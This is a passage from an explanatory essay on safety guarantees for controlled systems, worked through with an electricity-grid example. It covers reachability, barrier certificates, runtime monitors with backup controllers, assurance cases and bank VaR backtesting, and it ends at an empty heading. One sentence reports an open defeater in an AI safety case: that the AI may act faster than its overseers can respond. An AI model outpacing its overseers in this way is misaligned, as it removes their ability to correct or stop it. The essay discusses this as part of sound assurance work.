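The error-growth bound summarises all uncertainty in two numbers. *Reachability analysis* keeps more detail by computing the set of all states the system could be in at each step.

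1. Start with a set that certainly contains the real state, such as every state within measurement error of the reading.
2. Apply the model to the whole set, and enlarge the result by the largest error the model can make in one step.
3. Enclose the result in a simple shape that a computer can handle, and repeat.

If no step leaves out a possible state, the final set is a sound over-approximation, and the verifier only has to check that it contains nothing unsafe. But keeping every possible state makes the set wide. Suppose that each hour the set's half-width grows by 10% and then gains another 0.5% of load for model error. Starting from zero, it reaches 4.7% after seven hours, 5.7% after eight and 44% after a day. With a tolerance of 5%, the proof succeeds for seven hours. The simple shapes in step 3 add more width, because the next step treats every state inside them as possible, including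 corners that the system cannot reach.

Naderi, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings*, try to limit this growth for systems with unknown equations. They add variables so that a nonlinear system becomes approximately linear. If one quantity depends on the square of another, for example, treating the square as a third variable removes the nonlinearity. They then fit a linear model to recorded trajectories, bound its errors and compute the sets. They prove that the sets contain every state the real system can reach. In simulations and in experiments with a real autonomous vehicle, the sets were substantially tighter than those from a model-based method and a linear data-driven method, particularly over long horizons.

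The proof assumes that the unknown dynamics are smooth and have a Lipschitz constant, and that the noise always stays within a known set. Naderi and colleagues also have to extend the measured errors to states that are not in the data. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model's error is at most 0.2 at every recorded state and changes by at most 3 per unit of distance. If no state is more than 0.1 from a recorded one, the error is at most 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5 everywhere.

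This takes a lot of data when the system has many variables. With ten values per variable, four variables have 10,000 combinations and five have 100,000. Two years of hourly records contain 17,520 states, so they could not cover five variables even if no two hours were alike. The method in *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) updates its model during operation, which helps when conditions change. But its theorem for nonlinear systems also requires a Lipschitz condition and "sufficiently dense data".

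Naderi and colleagues do not count methods based on conformal prediction as formal methods, because these methods give statistical guarantees, not deterministic ones. The distinction is correct, but it matters less if the noise limit is just the largest disturbance on record, because that limit is then supported by the same kind of evidence as a measured horizon.

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) drops the noise limit for linear systems and extends to nonlinear systems without requiring a Lipschitz constant, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. The guarantee covers the whole horizon at once, and the number of recorded trajectories it needs does not grow with the length of the horizon. For the grid, the guarantee would again depend on whether tomorrow resembles the recorded days.

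### Barrier certificates

Some guarantees avoid forecasting altogether. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the system's state (unrelated to the norm limit above) that draws a line the system cannot cross. *BarrierBench* (2025), which credits the safety theorem to Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), gives three conditions for a system that changes continuously:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
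- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B is falling wherever it equals zero.

The system stays safe for all time because, to become unsafe, it would have to pass through a state where B is zero and rising, and the third condition rules out such states.

For example, suppose that a transformer is unsafe above 110 °C and starts below 100 °C. Circuit breakers limit its load so that, even on the hottest day, its temperature would settle at no more than 95 °C. In the model, the temperature moves towards its settling point by 0.3 degrees per hour for each degree of distance. At 100 °C, it falls by at least 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 degrees per hour, so it never rises above 100 °C, and showing this requires no load forecast. Let B be the temperature minus 100. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) shows that the states where B is zero or negative also form an over-approximation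 of all the states the system can reach, and this one does not widen with lead time.

The certificate still depends on a model of the dynamics, which in this example supplies the 0.3 and the 95 °C. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) states its safety theorem for a given model. The guarantee survives a moderate error in the model, because the temperature still falls at the boundary if the real rate of heating exceeds the modelled rate by less than 1.5 degrees per hour. This margin does not change over time, since the proof depends on the rate at the boundary and not on errors that accumulate along a path. But if a cooling pump fails and the settling point rises to 120 °C, the guarantee no longer holds.

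Random disturbances are harder to handle. If every hour carries at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful disturbance, whatever happened before, the chance of harm reaches at least 63% after a million hours, or 114 years, and keeps rising towards certainty. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) notes that safety over an infinite horizon is hard to achieve for most practical systems, which led researchers to develop barrier certificates for finite horizons. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) also fixes a finite horizon. In these cases the horizon is the period for which someone wants the guarantee, which need not be how far ahead a model predicts well.

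Barrier certificates suit harms, such as overheating, that a controller or the physics of the equipment can counter as they develop. They are much less useful when prevention has to begin long before the danger appears. For example, if a power station takes ten hours to start, the operator needs a forecast in the morning to decide whether the station will be needed that evening.

### Rules that hold in every possible world

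Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a scale for world models. At Level 5, the verifier proves that a specification holds in every possible world. They think engineers could meet this standard for sensors but not for social phenomena. They also list tasks that they expect to need little world modelling, none of which requires predicting what will happen next week. Examples include building computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

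These proofs exclude a correspondingly narrow set of harms. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without a world model, people can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause. A proof about the login program does not protect against a thief who has the right password. A synthesiser that provably refuses every sequence on a list may still make a dangerous one that the list omits. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines, and they want proofs that cover the hardware too. Such proofs would need a model of the hardware's physics.

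The grid operator could use a rule of this kind for the water heaters. A verifier could prove that the control software never orders more than 50,000 heaters off at once, regardless of the weather or what customers do. This proof would rule out the surge from a million heaters at seven o'clock, and it would need no backtest. It would not show that the operator can prevent a blackout, because switching off 50,000 heaters might not be enough on the coldest evening in ten years.

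## Can monitoring during operation make up for an uncertain horizon?

On the coldest evening in ten years, the load would probably rise above the forecast for some time before anyone lost power. A computer that compared the two every few minutes could detect this and switch the grid to a more cautious controller. The component that compares them is called a *runtime monitor*, and the cautious controller follows a *backup policy*.

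Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want both guarantees and monitoring. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, proposes controllers with finite-horizon guarantees and a backup that takes over when verification of the main controller fails. The backup may perform less well, but it should be safe in more situations. Dalrymple also wants people to monitor whether incoming data fit the world model, especially the claims that the safety proof makes about it. He names electricity grids as a possible early demonstration. A guarantee with a measured premise needs a monitor, although Hatfield-Dodds objected that a real guarantee would not.

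### A simpler controller in reserve

Engineers have built control systems this way for decades. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the standard design, *Simplex*, to about twenty years earlier. An advanced controller that needs no verification normally runs the system, and a verified decision module switches to a verified baseline controller when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same design to learned controllers, which stay in control only while the monitor finds that the safety conditions hold.

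The decision module has to switch while the baseline controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the baseline controller, starting there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall isn't in a recoverable state, even though it is still undamaged. A common technique is to switch before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable set, with a margin calculated from the fastest possible change and the length of a time step. If the grid's reserve can fall by at most 200 megawatts a minute and the module checks every five minutes, it has to switch while the reserve is still 1,000 megawatts above what the baseline controller needs. This margin depends on the assumption that the reserve can't fall faster than 200 megawatts a minute.

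Some systems have an obvious backup. Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Many robots can stop, but a power grid can't use that as a backup because a shutdown is the harm it needs to prevent. A grid's backup might return to the dispatchers' old schedules, start every available generator and buy power at any price, and the operator would still need some forecast to know whether that was enough.

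Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup, or baseline, controller. In one of their case studies, neural-network controllers provably kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the controllers occasionally produced unsafe commands. Such checks still rely on a model of how the system will respond over the next few steps.

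### What ModelPlex proves

The designer of a monitor has to decide what to check. Checking the safety requirement itself, such as "no customer has lost power", is no use because the alarm would come too late. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the checks from a verified model instead. Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. At least once every ε seconds, a controller reads the level x and sets the net inflow f. With a maximum level m, the model allows only

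$$f \le \frac{m - x}{\varepsilon},$$

so the tank cannot overflow before the next reading. The method then has four steps.

1. Before operation, a theorem prover shows that every run of the model from an allowed starting state is safe.
2. The prover derives an arithmetic formula that is true of two successive readings only if the model could have moved from one to the other.
3. During operation, the monitor puts each new pair of readings into the formula.
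4. As long as the formula has been true every time, the tank is in a state that the model can reach, and step 1 shows that all such states are safe.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the level is 94 litres and the controller runs every ten seconds. The model allows an inflow of up to 0.6 litres per second. The controller chooses 0.5, so the next reading should be 99 litres. A reading of 99.7 litres makes the formula false because water is coming from somewhere outside the model, even though the tank has not overflowed. In practice the monitor has to allow for small effects that the model leaves out.

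Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the monitor's formula holds, the earlier safety proof applies to the current run of the real system. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which uses ModelPlex to check rules for self-driving cars, describes the new state as inheriting the safety proof. The theorem covers the run up to the latest reading. It also implies that everything the *model* could do next is safe, but not that the real system will keep behaving like the model. If the grid's monitor has been satisfied from midnight to noon, the load has been inside the error envelope at every reading in that time, but it may still leave the envelope at six in the evening.

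Mitsch and Platzer add a *prediction monitor*, which checks before each action whether any disturbance within a stated bound could make the system unsafe before the next control cycle. If so, a fail-safe action replaces the proposed one. They explain that no safety guarantee is possible without such a bound on how far reality can depart from the model. When no bound is available, their method still detects departures at each reading, but it can then only reduce the danger as far as possible.

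For the grid, the prediction monitor needs an error envelope that holds for one control cycle instead of 24 hours. This is much easier to support with evidence, since the backtest error was 1.0% at one hour and 4.6% at 24 hours.

In a later paper, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove when a fallback can restore safety. If the controller issues a bad command, the monitor can catch it before it takes effect, and the fallback's command keeps the system safe. If the physical world departs from the model, the monitor can detect this only from the results. Their theorem then guarantees recovery if the fallback acts from the start of the departure, but the alarm comes after that. They note that a physical system, unlike software, can't undo a step and try something else.

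### Detection, recovery and harm

Monitoring therefore works only if the error leaves enough time. Let T_d be the time from the first detectable error to the alarm, T_r the time from the alarm to a safe state, and T_h the time from the first detectable error to harm. The condition is

$$T_d + T_r < T_h.$$

The following times are invented. Ordinary fluctuations hide any error below 1% of load, the alarm sounds at 3%, and harm begins at 5%, when the reserve runs out. The backup policy starts gas turbines, which takes 40 minutes.

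One afternoon a cold front arrives early, and the load rises above the forecast, with the error growing by two percentage points an hour. The error passes 1% at 14:00 and 3% at 15:00, and it would reach 5% at 16:00. The turbines are running by 15:40. Detection and recovery take 60 + 40 = 100 minutes out of the 120 available, so the condition holds with 20 minutes to spare.

The surge from the million water heaters is much faster. When they come back on at seven, the load rises by one percentage point a minute. The error passes 1% at 19:01, 3% at 19:03 and 5% at 19:05. Detection and recovery would take 2 + 40 = 42 minutes, and only four are available. An alarm at 1% would reduce the detection time to zero, but the turbines would still be 36 minutes late. A faster backup could work if the operator can switch the heaters off again within a minute, because detection and recovery would then take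 three minutes and the condition would hold. The tanks would still be cold, so the backup would have to reconnect them in small groups, and the safety argument would have to cover the radio link to the heaters.

A more sensitive alarm gives the operator more time but sounds more often when nothing is wrong. With normally distributed errors and the backtest's 4.6% error at 24 hours, the load at that hour would differ from the forecast by more than 3% on about half of all days. An operator with an alarm set at 3% would therefore rely on the backup much of the time. Requiring an error to last 15 minutes before the alarm sounds would remove some false alarms, but it would cut the margin in the cold-front case from 20 minutes to five.

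When the turbines are the backup, the operator has to show that the error always takes more than 40 minutes to grow from the alarm threshold of 3% to 5%. The backtest's error curve doesn't show this because it averages over days, which hides the fastest rises. Even the fastest rise in two years of records may be slower than some future ones, since the dispatchers never caused a surge like the one from the water heaters.

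### Errors that give no warning

Some errors leave no sign before the harm. Suppose a reserve generator's starter motor has failed. The load follows the forecast and every reading agrees with the model, until a power station trips and the reserve doesn't start. Other errors leave signs that the monitor doesn't measure. For example, a monitor that measures only the total load will miss an overloaded line between two cities if their forecast errors cancel in the total. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) discuss a related difficulty, which is that the variables that determine whether a model is accurate may be impossible to measure, so a monitor has to draw indirect conclusions from those it can. ModelPlex also checks only when readings arrive, and without a limit on the disturbance, anything could happen between readings.

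Another kind of silent error can arise when a decision has to be made early. A power station that takes ten hours to start has to start at eight in the morning to be ready by six in the evening. Suppose the morning forecast puts the evening load 9% too low, so the operator leaves the station off. The load follows the forecast until five, when the monitor can first detect the error. By then, the operator is nine hours too late to have the station ready by six. The readings were correct and the forecast was good until five, so no check on current data could have found the mistake sooner.

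The operator could compare the morning's forecast for the evening with a newer one made at noon. A large difference would be a useful warning, but it would come too late for this station. The two forecasts can also agree and both be too low, like the members of an ensemble, because they come from the same model. For decisions like this one, the safety argument still depends on the long horizon.

### Experiments with learned monitors

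A learned world model can also supply the warning. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested this in two simulated tasks. A small robot had to reach a series of goals without touching hazards, and touching one ended the episode. Younger trained world models on recorded runs, along with a *learned barrier*, a network that estimates the distance to the nearest hazard. At every step, a planner chose the next ten actions, and Younger recorded whether the plan met the barrier condition. This required the world model's predicted path to stay outside a safety margin and close at most 5% of the remaining distance to that margin per step.

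Younger pooled six models and all margins of at least 10 centimetres, which gave 720 episodes per planner. For all but one planner, a violation followed within ten steps about once in 2,000 steps after a plan that met the barrier, and about once in 30 after a plan that didn't. The rates were higher, at once in 900 and once in 15, for the planner that started each search from its own previous plan without sampling alternatives. For every planner, between 93% and 98% of violations came after a plan that didn't meet the barrier.

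These are good figures for a warning, but Younger had no backup controller to act on it. With the better planners, 21% to 25% of episodes in the main comparison still ended in a violation, most of them after a warning. A backup might have prevented many of these if it could recover within ten steps. It would also have taken over often, because about 29 of every 30 failed plans led to no violation within ten steps. The robot's sensors reported its distance from hazards, and the training data came from the same tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the barrier would still give warnings after conditions changed.

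Two other groups studied how a monitor should adapt when the model is wrong. Both used *safety filters*, which override a proposed action that looks unsafe. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a network to score the safety of each action and hands control to a learned backup when the score falls below a threshold. The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès raises or lowers that threshold as errors appear. In a simulated driving task, a fixed threshold allowed about 140 unsafe steps in 1,000, while the adaptive one allowed between 20 and 54, depending on its target error rate. The car reached only about one goal per run with either filter, compared with about six without a filter.

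Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee "soft" because it limits only the long-run share of errors. They do not certify that the backup is safe. They also count unsafe steps using the learned safety score rather than collisions, so a mistake in the score could make the filter look better than it is.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a case where such a mistake mattered. Cao and Bansal trained filters for a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The error signal that Huriot and colleagues use stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. That signal compares an output of the learned safety network with a target that the same network helps to compute, so the two can match while both are wrong. Disagreement among an ensemble of models, another common warning sign,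 was no higher inside the zone than outside it.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares the state that the world model predicted with the state inferred from the latest camera image, then assumes the worst state within the range of recent errors. In the slippery zone, these errors rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time. In another 480 tests, they replayed recorded successes and failures on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they fed the world model delayed images, their filter rescued about twice as many failing runs as the best alternative.

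They state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. They do prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the range the filter allows for, but the limit is loose. With the settings they used on the robot, it ensures with 75% probability that the error exceeds that range on no more than about 45% of steps in a long run. The proof also requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and the filter's recovery actions can break that condition if the calibration runs contain no similar actions.

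For the grid, these results favour a monitor that compares forecasts with meter readings over one that compares forecasts with each other. Such a monitor can still detect an error only after it appears.

### Renewing the certificate every midnight

The operator reissues the 24-hour certificate every midnight, so the risks add up. A harm bound of one in a million per day becomes at most 365 in a million per year, or about 0.04%. The bound on envelope failures is much weaker. Two years without one can only limit the rate to 0.41% per day, even if the days are independent and alike, and at that rate the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 78%. The real chance may be far lower, but the record doesn't rule out 78%. Reissuing the same certificate with the same model doesn't reduce the risk. Renewal helps when the operator uses new information, for example by refusing to issue a certificate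 after a day of unusually large errors.

Each window must also end in a state from which the system can be kept safe. A controller could meet its 24-hour specification by emptying every hydroelectric reservoir to keep the lights on until midnight, leaving no water to generate power in the morning. The specification must therefore also require the grid to be recoverable at midnight, so that the backup can take over if the verifier finds no proof for the next day.

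Whether the reservoirs are full enough at midnight depends on tomorrow's load, so a certificate for today must assume something about tomorrow. This brings back part of the problem that short certificates were meant to avoid. The operator could plan for the highest load the backup might have to meet, which requires less knowledge than a forecast but keeps a lot of water in reserve.

### Evidence about recovery

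With a monitor and a backup, an envelope failure need not lead to harm. Let q be the probability that harm follows anyway once the load has left the envelope. If the proof of δ covers the whole arrangement, including days when a false alarm puts the backup in charge, the daily bound falls from δ + η to

$$\delta + \eta\,q.$$

With η at 0.41%, the chance of harm in a year is at most about 14% if q is 10%, and about 1.5% if q is 1%. The operator now depends less on the claim that the load will stay inside the envelope and more on the claim that the monitor and backup will act in time when it leaves.

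That claim needs its own evidence, and the two clean years provide none because they contain no envelope failures. To be 95% confident that q is at most 10%, the operator would need 29 successful recoveries in a row. At one failure every eight months, that would take about 19 years.

Drills are quicker. The operator can feed the monitor a false load reading, wait for the alarm and time the turbines, and could do this 29 times in a few months. This is good evidence about the recovery time on ordinary days, but weaker evidence about detection, because whoever designs the drill will probably choose an error that the monitor was built to find. A drill on a mild day in May also does not show that the turbines will start in January, when the cold that drives up the load may have frozen their fuel lines.

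## What would make the horizon an auditable assumption?

The grid operator's safety argument rests on a proof, two years of forecast errors, a monitor and some drills. A regulator given these as four separate files could easily miss a gap between them, such as a drill that timed a different alarm from the one in the proof. Engineers combine such material in an *assurance case* (or safety case), a structured argument from evidence to a safety claim. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reader can inspect, such as a proof or a test record.

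A forecasting model does not supply this argument by itself. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes prediction, which estimates what will happen, from assurance, which justifies confidence that a system will stay within acceptable limits. She notes that operating assumptions and uncertainty bounds often remain outside the world model. Someone therefore has to record them separately, including the assumed prediction horizon.

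### Doubts about reasoning and doubts about evidence

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a strict way to build assurance cases, treating the informal argument as an approximation to a deductively valid proof. Every reasoning step must be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. Evidence must cross a threshold of credibility before it can support a claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which presents software for checking such cases, explains that the method separates deductive reasoning from inductive reasoning, which reasons from observed cases to new ones.

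For the grid, a proof can remove doubt about the deductive steps, but not about the inductive step from 730 recorded days to a claim about tomorrow.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reproduces Bloomfield and Rushby's list of the doubts that can remain in a finished safety case. The reasoning may not be deductive, or the evidence may be poor, for instance because a meter was faulty. A step may also be valid but not sound in the context of use, such as an argument about total load when the danger is on one line. The paper adds a category for doubts about the operating environment, such as the new aluminium smelter, and suggests monitoring as one way to manage them. All of these doubts except the one about deduction can apply to a measured horizon.

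Bloomfield and Rushby want the builders of a case to search for *defeaters*, reasons a claim might be false or a step might fail, and to record what they did about each one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) remarks that all safety engineers question their own arguments but often leave this implicit. Its examples of defeaters include untreated hazards and personal bias in the case.

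A defeater that survives investigation can either show that a claim is false or remove the support for it. If the claim is "the load stayed in the band in every test window" and someone finds a window in which it did not, the claim is false. If someone objects that demand may have changed since customers bought heat pumps, and nobody can answer the objection, the claim loses its support but may still be true. Most objections to a horizon are of this second, milder kind, which makes them easy to dismiss.

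*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows such a record in a case for an advanced AI system. The main claim has a target of one in 10,000. One defeater in the table is that this target has no derivation and no assessment of confidence. It is listed as open and of moderate severity. Another, unresolved and of high severity, is that the AI may act faster than its overseers can respond. The paper warns against treating an open defeater as evidence that the case will fail, but a regulator can still use the table to decide what to question.

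Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that a single measurement cannot capture confidence. They judge it from the positive argument, the defeaters and the remaining doubts. On this view, an auditor needs to know more about the horizon than that the envelope failure probability (η) is at most 0.41% with "95% confidence".

### An entry for the load model

The operator could put the rest in a one-page entry that accompanies the proof. The details below are invented, like the rest of the example.

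| Item | Entry | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, tolerance, error measure | 24 hours; 5% of total load; largest error at any hour | Using a horizon for total load as if it covered each line |
| Data | 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2026; 730 windows, worth about 146 independent ones | Counting one five-day cold spell as five successes |
| Conditions covered | Human dispatchers in control; −9 °C to 34 °C; at most 50,000 water heaters off at once | Applying the record to weather or a controller that it does not contain |
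| Rule for choosing H | Lead time at which average error reaches 5%, rounded down; four model versions tried on the same windows | Mistaking the luckiest of several results for a typical one |
| Bound on η | Load left the band in 219 windows; η at most about 37%, with 95% confidence | Reading an average error as a promise about each day |
| Known structural errors | No term for new heat pumps; heating 3% too low, steelworks 3% too high | Relying on two errors that happen to cancel |
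| Void if | Any error exceeds 15%; the controller orders more than 50,000 heaters off; anyone retrains the model | Keeping the claim after its evidence has lapsed |
| Expires | 31 December 2026 | Drift too slow to trigger the line above |
| Checked by | An engineer outside the forecasting team, who reran the backtest from raw meter data | Mistakes the forecasters share, and their interest in a long horizon |

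The line on η would rule out this certificate. An average error of 4.6% at 24 hours is consistent with as many as 219 breaches, and anyone required to report that count could not also claim an η of 0.4%.

The operator can repair the entry by shortening the horizon or widening the band. At 24 hours, the band would have to be about 15% of load for the record to show no misses. That is three times the reserve the operator holds, so the operator would have to buy more, and a regulator could see why from the entry. Even with the wider band, the entry would have to give the limit on η as 2.0%, not 0.41%, because the 730 windows are equivalent to only about 146 independent ones.

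Awkwardly, the line on conditions also means that the entry stops covering the grid on the first day the AI takes control.

Each known structural error should be recorded in detail. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for every defeater, with fields for the rationale, the underlying assumption and the severity. For the heat pumps, the rationale might be sales figures, the assumption might be that customers install 40,000 a year, and the severity might be half a percentage point of extra error each winter. If sales double, a reviewer knows which judgement to reopen. According to the paper, such detail matters most when someone dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can then check the reasoning.

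### How supervisors test banks' models

Bank supervisors have audited a measured premise of this kind for three decades. A bank's one-day *value-at-risk* (VaR) is the loss that its trading should exceed on only one day in a hundred, according to its model. In the grid's terms, it is an error envelope with a horizon of one day and an η of 1%. The model helps determine how much capital the bank must hold, so a bank can save money with a model that understates its losses. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) therefore added regular comparison with actual results to the international rules.

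The current version, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, works as follows.

1. Each day the bank compares its trading result with the VaR. A loss larger than the VaR is an *exception*, and so is a day on which either figure is missing.
2. The supervisor counts the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model produces 2.5 on average.
3. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, with no penalty. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, where a multiplier on the capital requirement rises from 1.50 to between 1.70 and 1.92. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2.00 and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.
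4. The bank documents and explains every exception.

Under a separate limit, an individual trading desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, has to calculate its capital by the regulators' standard formula. Much like a backup policy, this formula is cruder than the bank's model but does not depend on it.

Supervisors test a bank's risk model at a one-day horizon, but the capital rules also rely on it for longer periods. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that comparing risk measures for those longer periods with actual results would probably not be meaningful, since banks change their portfolios in the meantime. Trading can distort the comparison even within a day, so a bank computes its result twice, once as it happened and once as if nobody had traded, and the version with more exceptions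 counts. A grid operator could similarly record the load error both as it occurred and with an estimate of the controller's influence removed, although that estimate would need its own model.

The test is weak. The guidance gives the probabilities behind the table below, assuming independent days.

| True chance of an exception per day | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
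| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that fails twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of a year in the green zone. A stricter limit would catch more bad models but reject more good ones, and no single limit keeps both mistakes rare. The Committee says this is why it uses three zones, with the supervisor asking for more information before acting when a model is in the amber zone.

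Under the same rule, if the grid operator claims an η of 0.41% and counts breaches over 365 days, amber begins at four breaches and red at eight. A model with a true η of 1%, more than twice the claim, would still have about an even chance of a green year. An annual count can expose a badly wrong η, but a moderately wrong one may go undetected for years.

### What happened in the crisis

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, examined daily figures from five large US banks. Before June 2007, most of the banks had almost no exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the bank's VaR. During the crisis, exceptions occurred on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two.

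Over the whole period, the exception rate at four of the five banks was not significantly different from the intended 1%, but the exceptions were strongly clustered at every bank. Quiet years can offset a crisis in the average. For example, 1,500 days without an exception followed by 500 days at a 4% rate average exactly 1%. A certificate showing only the long-run rate would have looked sound even after the worst losses.

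O'Brien and Szerszen attribute the failures to the banks' models adjusting slowly. The models used one to five years of market history, and their risk estimates took months to respond while profits and losses swung from week to week. A simpler statistical model, which raises its estimate after volatile days, had fewer exceptions and they did not cluster, though it raised its estimate too much after single large losses.

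The error measure also had a fault. The banks' reported trading results included fees, commissions and interest, whereas VaR covered only changes in the value of positions. This steady income offset some losses and made the models look more cautious than they were. New rules in 2013 required banks to exclude it. An auditor could have found this problem in a year when markets were calm by checking how errors were defined, not just how many were counted.

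The Swiss bank UBS has a record especially similar to the grid's. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reported that UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99% level in one quarter, its first since 1998. The quarter appears to be the third of 2007, which would make the clean run about nine years, or some 2,250 trading days, about three times the operator's 730 days. If those days had been independent and had the same chance of an exception, the 95% upper confidence limit on that daily chance would have been 0.13%. In the following quarter, exceptions occurred on about 25% of trading days.

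Other studies suggest that models err in both directions. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, found that seven large international banks overstated their VaR before and after the crisis, with mixed results during it. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, also found US banks' estimates too conservative after the crisis. A bank that has just had a string of exceptions has good reason to widen its band, but a wide band in calm markets is little evidence of how well it will hold in the next crisis.

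The backtest detected the failures, but slowly. If exceptions occur on 4% of trading days, five take 125 trading days on average and ten take a full year. At 10%, they take 50 and 100 days. Supervisors could then raise a bank's capital requirement, but the bank had already taken the losses.

Since the crisis, the Basel Committee has added a test for faults in the model. It compares the daily profits computed by a desk's risk model with those from the bank's full pricing of the same positions, so it can find simplifications that matter before they cause an exception. Regulators have been slow to enforce it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) keeps 1 January 2027 as the start date for the new market-risk rules, after two postponements, but uses the test only for monitoring until the end of 2029, so the results won't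 directly affect capital before then.

The Commission says that desks had trouble passing the test even where their models may not have been at fault, and that other jurisdictions had already relaxed it. It expects the UK to allow internal models under the new rules from 2028, and reports that the US reopened consultation in March 2026 without a start date. According to KPMG, the UK regulator began consulting in June 2026 on how to calibrate its own model performance tests.

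### ARIA's change of course

No AI system has yet had thirty years of such supervision, but the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) has had to decide where to attempt guarantees first. In the 2024 thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple wanted finite-horizon guarantees and applications that were "predictable in principle", meaning that sensitivity to initial conditions would not overwhelm the predictions. The applications also had to involve phenomena that scientists already understood and could measure in enough detail. Teams of humans would audit the world models, because the whole certification would depend on those models.

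These criteria favour long horizons but don't specify how long. The thesis lists electricity demand forecasting "on various time scales" and weather prediction as possible applications. Weather is predictable in principle three days ahead but not three months ahead, so the criterion is incomplete without a lead time.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning strand and put its effort into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which could protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. He favoured it because he wanted results sooner and feedback is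 faster in information technology.

Nora Ammann, who followed Dalrymple as programme director, published a new thesis in May 2026 that moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into the tools and makes cybersecurity the initial focus. She gives a second reason for the change, that early international agreement on the original approach had become less likely. Neither account mentions prediction horizons as a reason. The new focus makes them less pressing, though, because proving which messages a firewall lets through doesn't require forecasting tomorrow's load.

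Ammann's thesis is more explicit about premises. Ammann writes that as AI agents produce more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. ARIA is funding tools to help them find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The planned database will accept only theorems with checked proofs, and Ammann describes these theorems as true relative to the checker and its axioms. If the grid operator stored a safety theorem there, the 24-hour horizon would be one of those axioms.

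Under the thesis, organisations should also be able to share proofs without changing what the proofs claim. If a neighbouring grid imported the operator's proof without the model entry, its staff would have a valid theorem but would not know when it stopped applying.

The thesis still lists energy dispatch and forecasting as possible applications, along with the combination of a main controller, a monitor and a backup. For scientific models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, however, it suggests that verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". Presumably a checker would look for contradictions between a model's parts, or between its assumptions and its data. For example, it could find that the load model and the reserve model assume different temperatures for the same evening. This would be useful, but it could not establish a horizon, because two models can assume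 the same temperature and both be wrong.

### When an audit becomes a ritual

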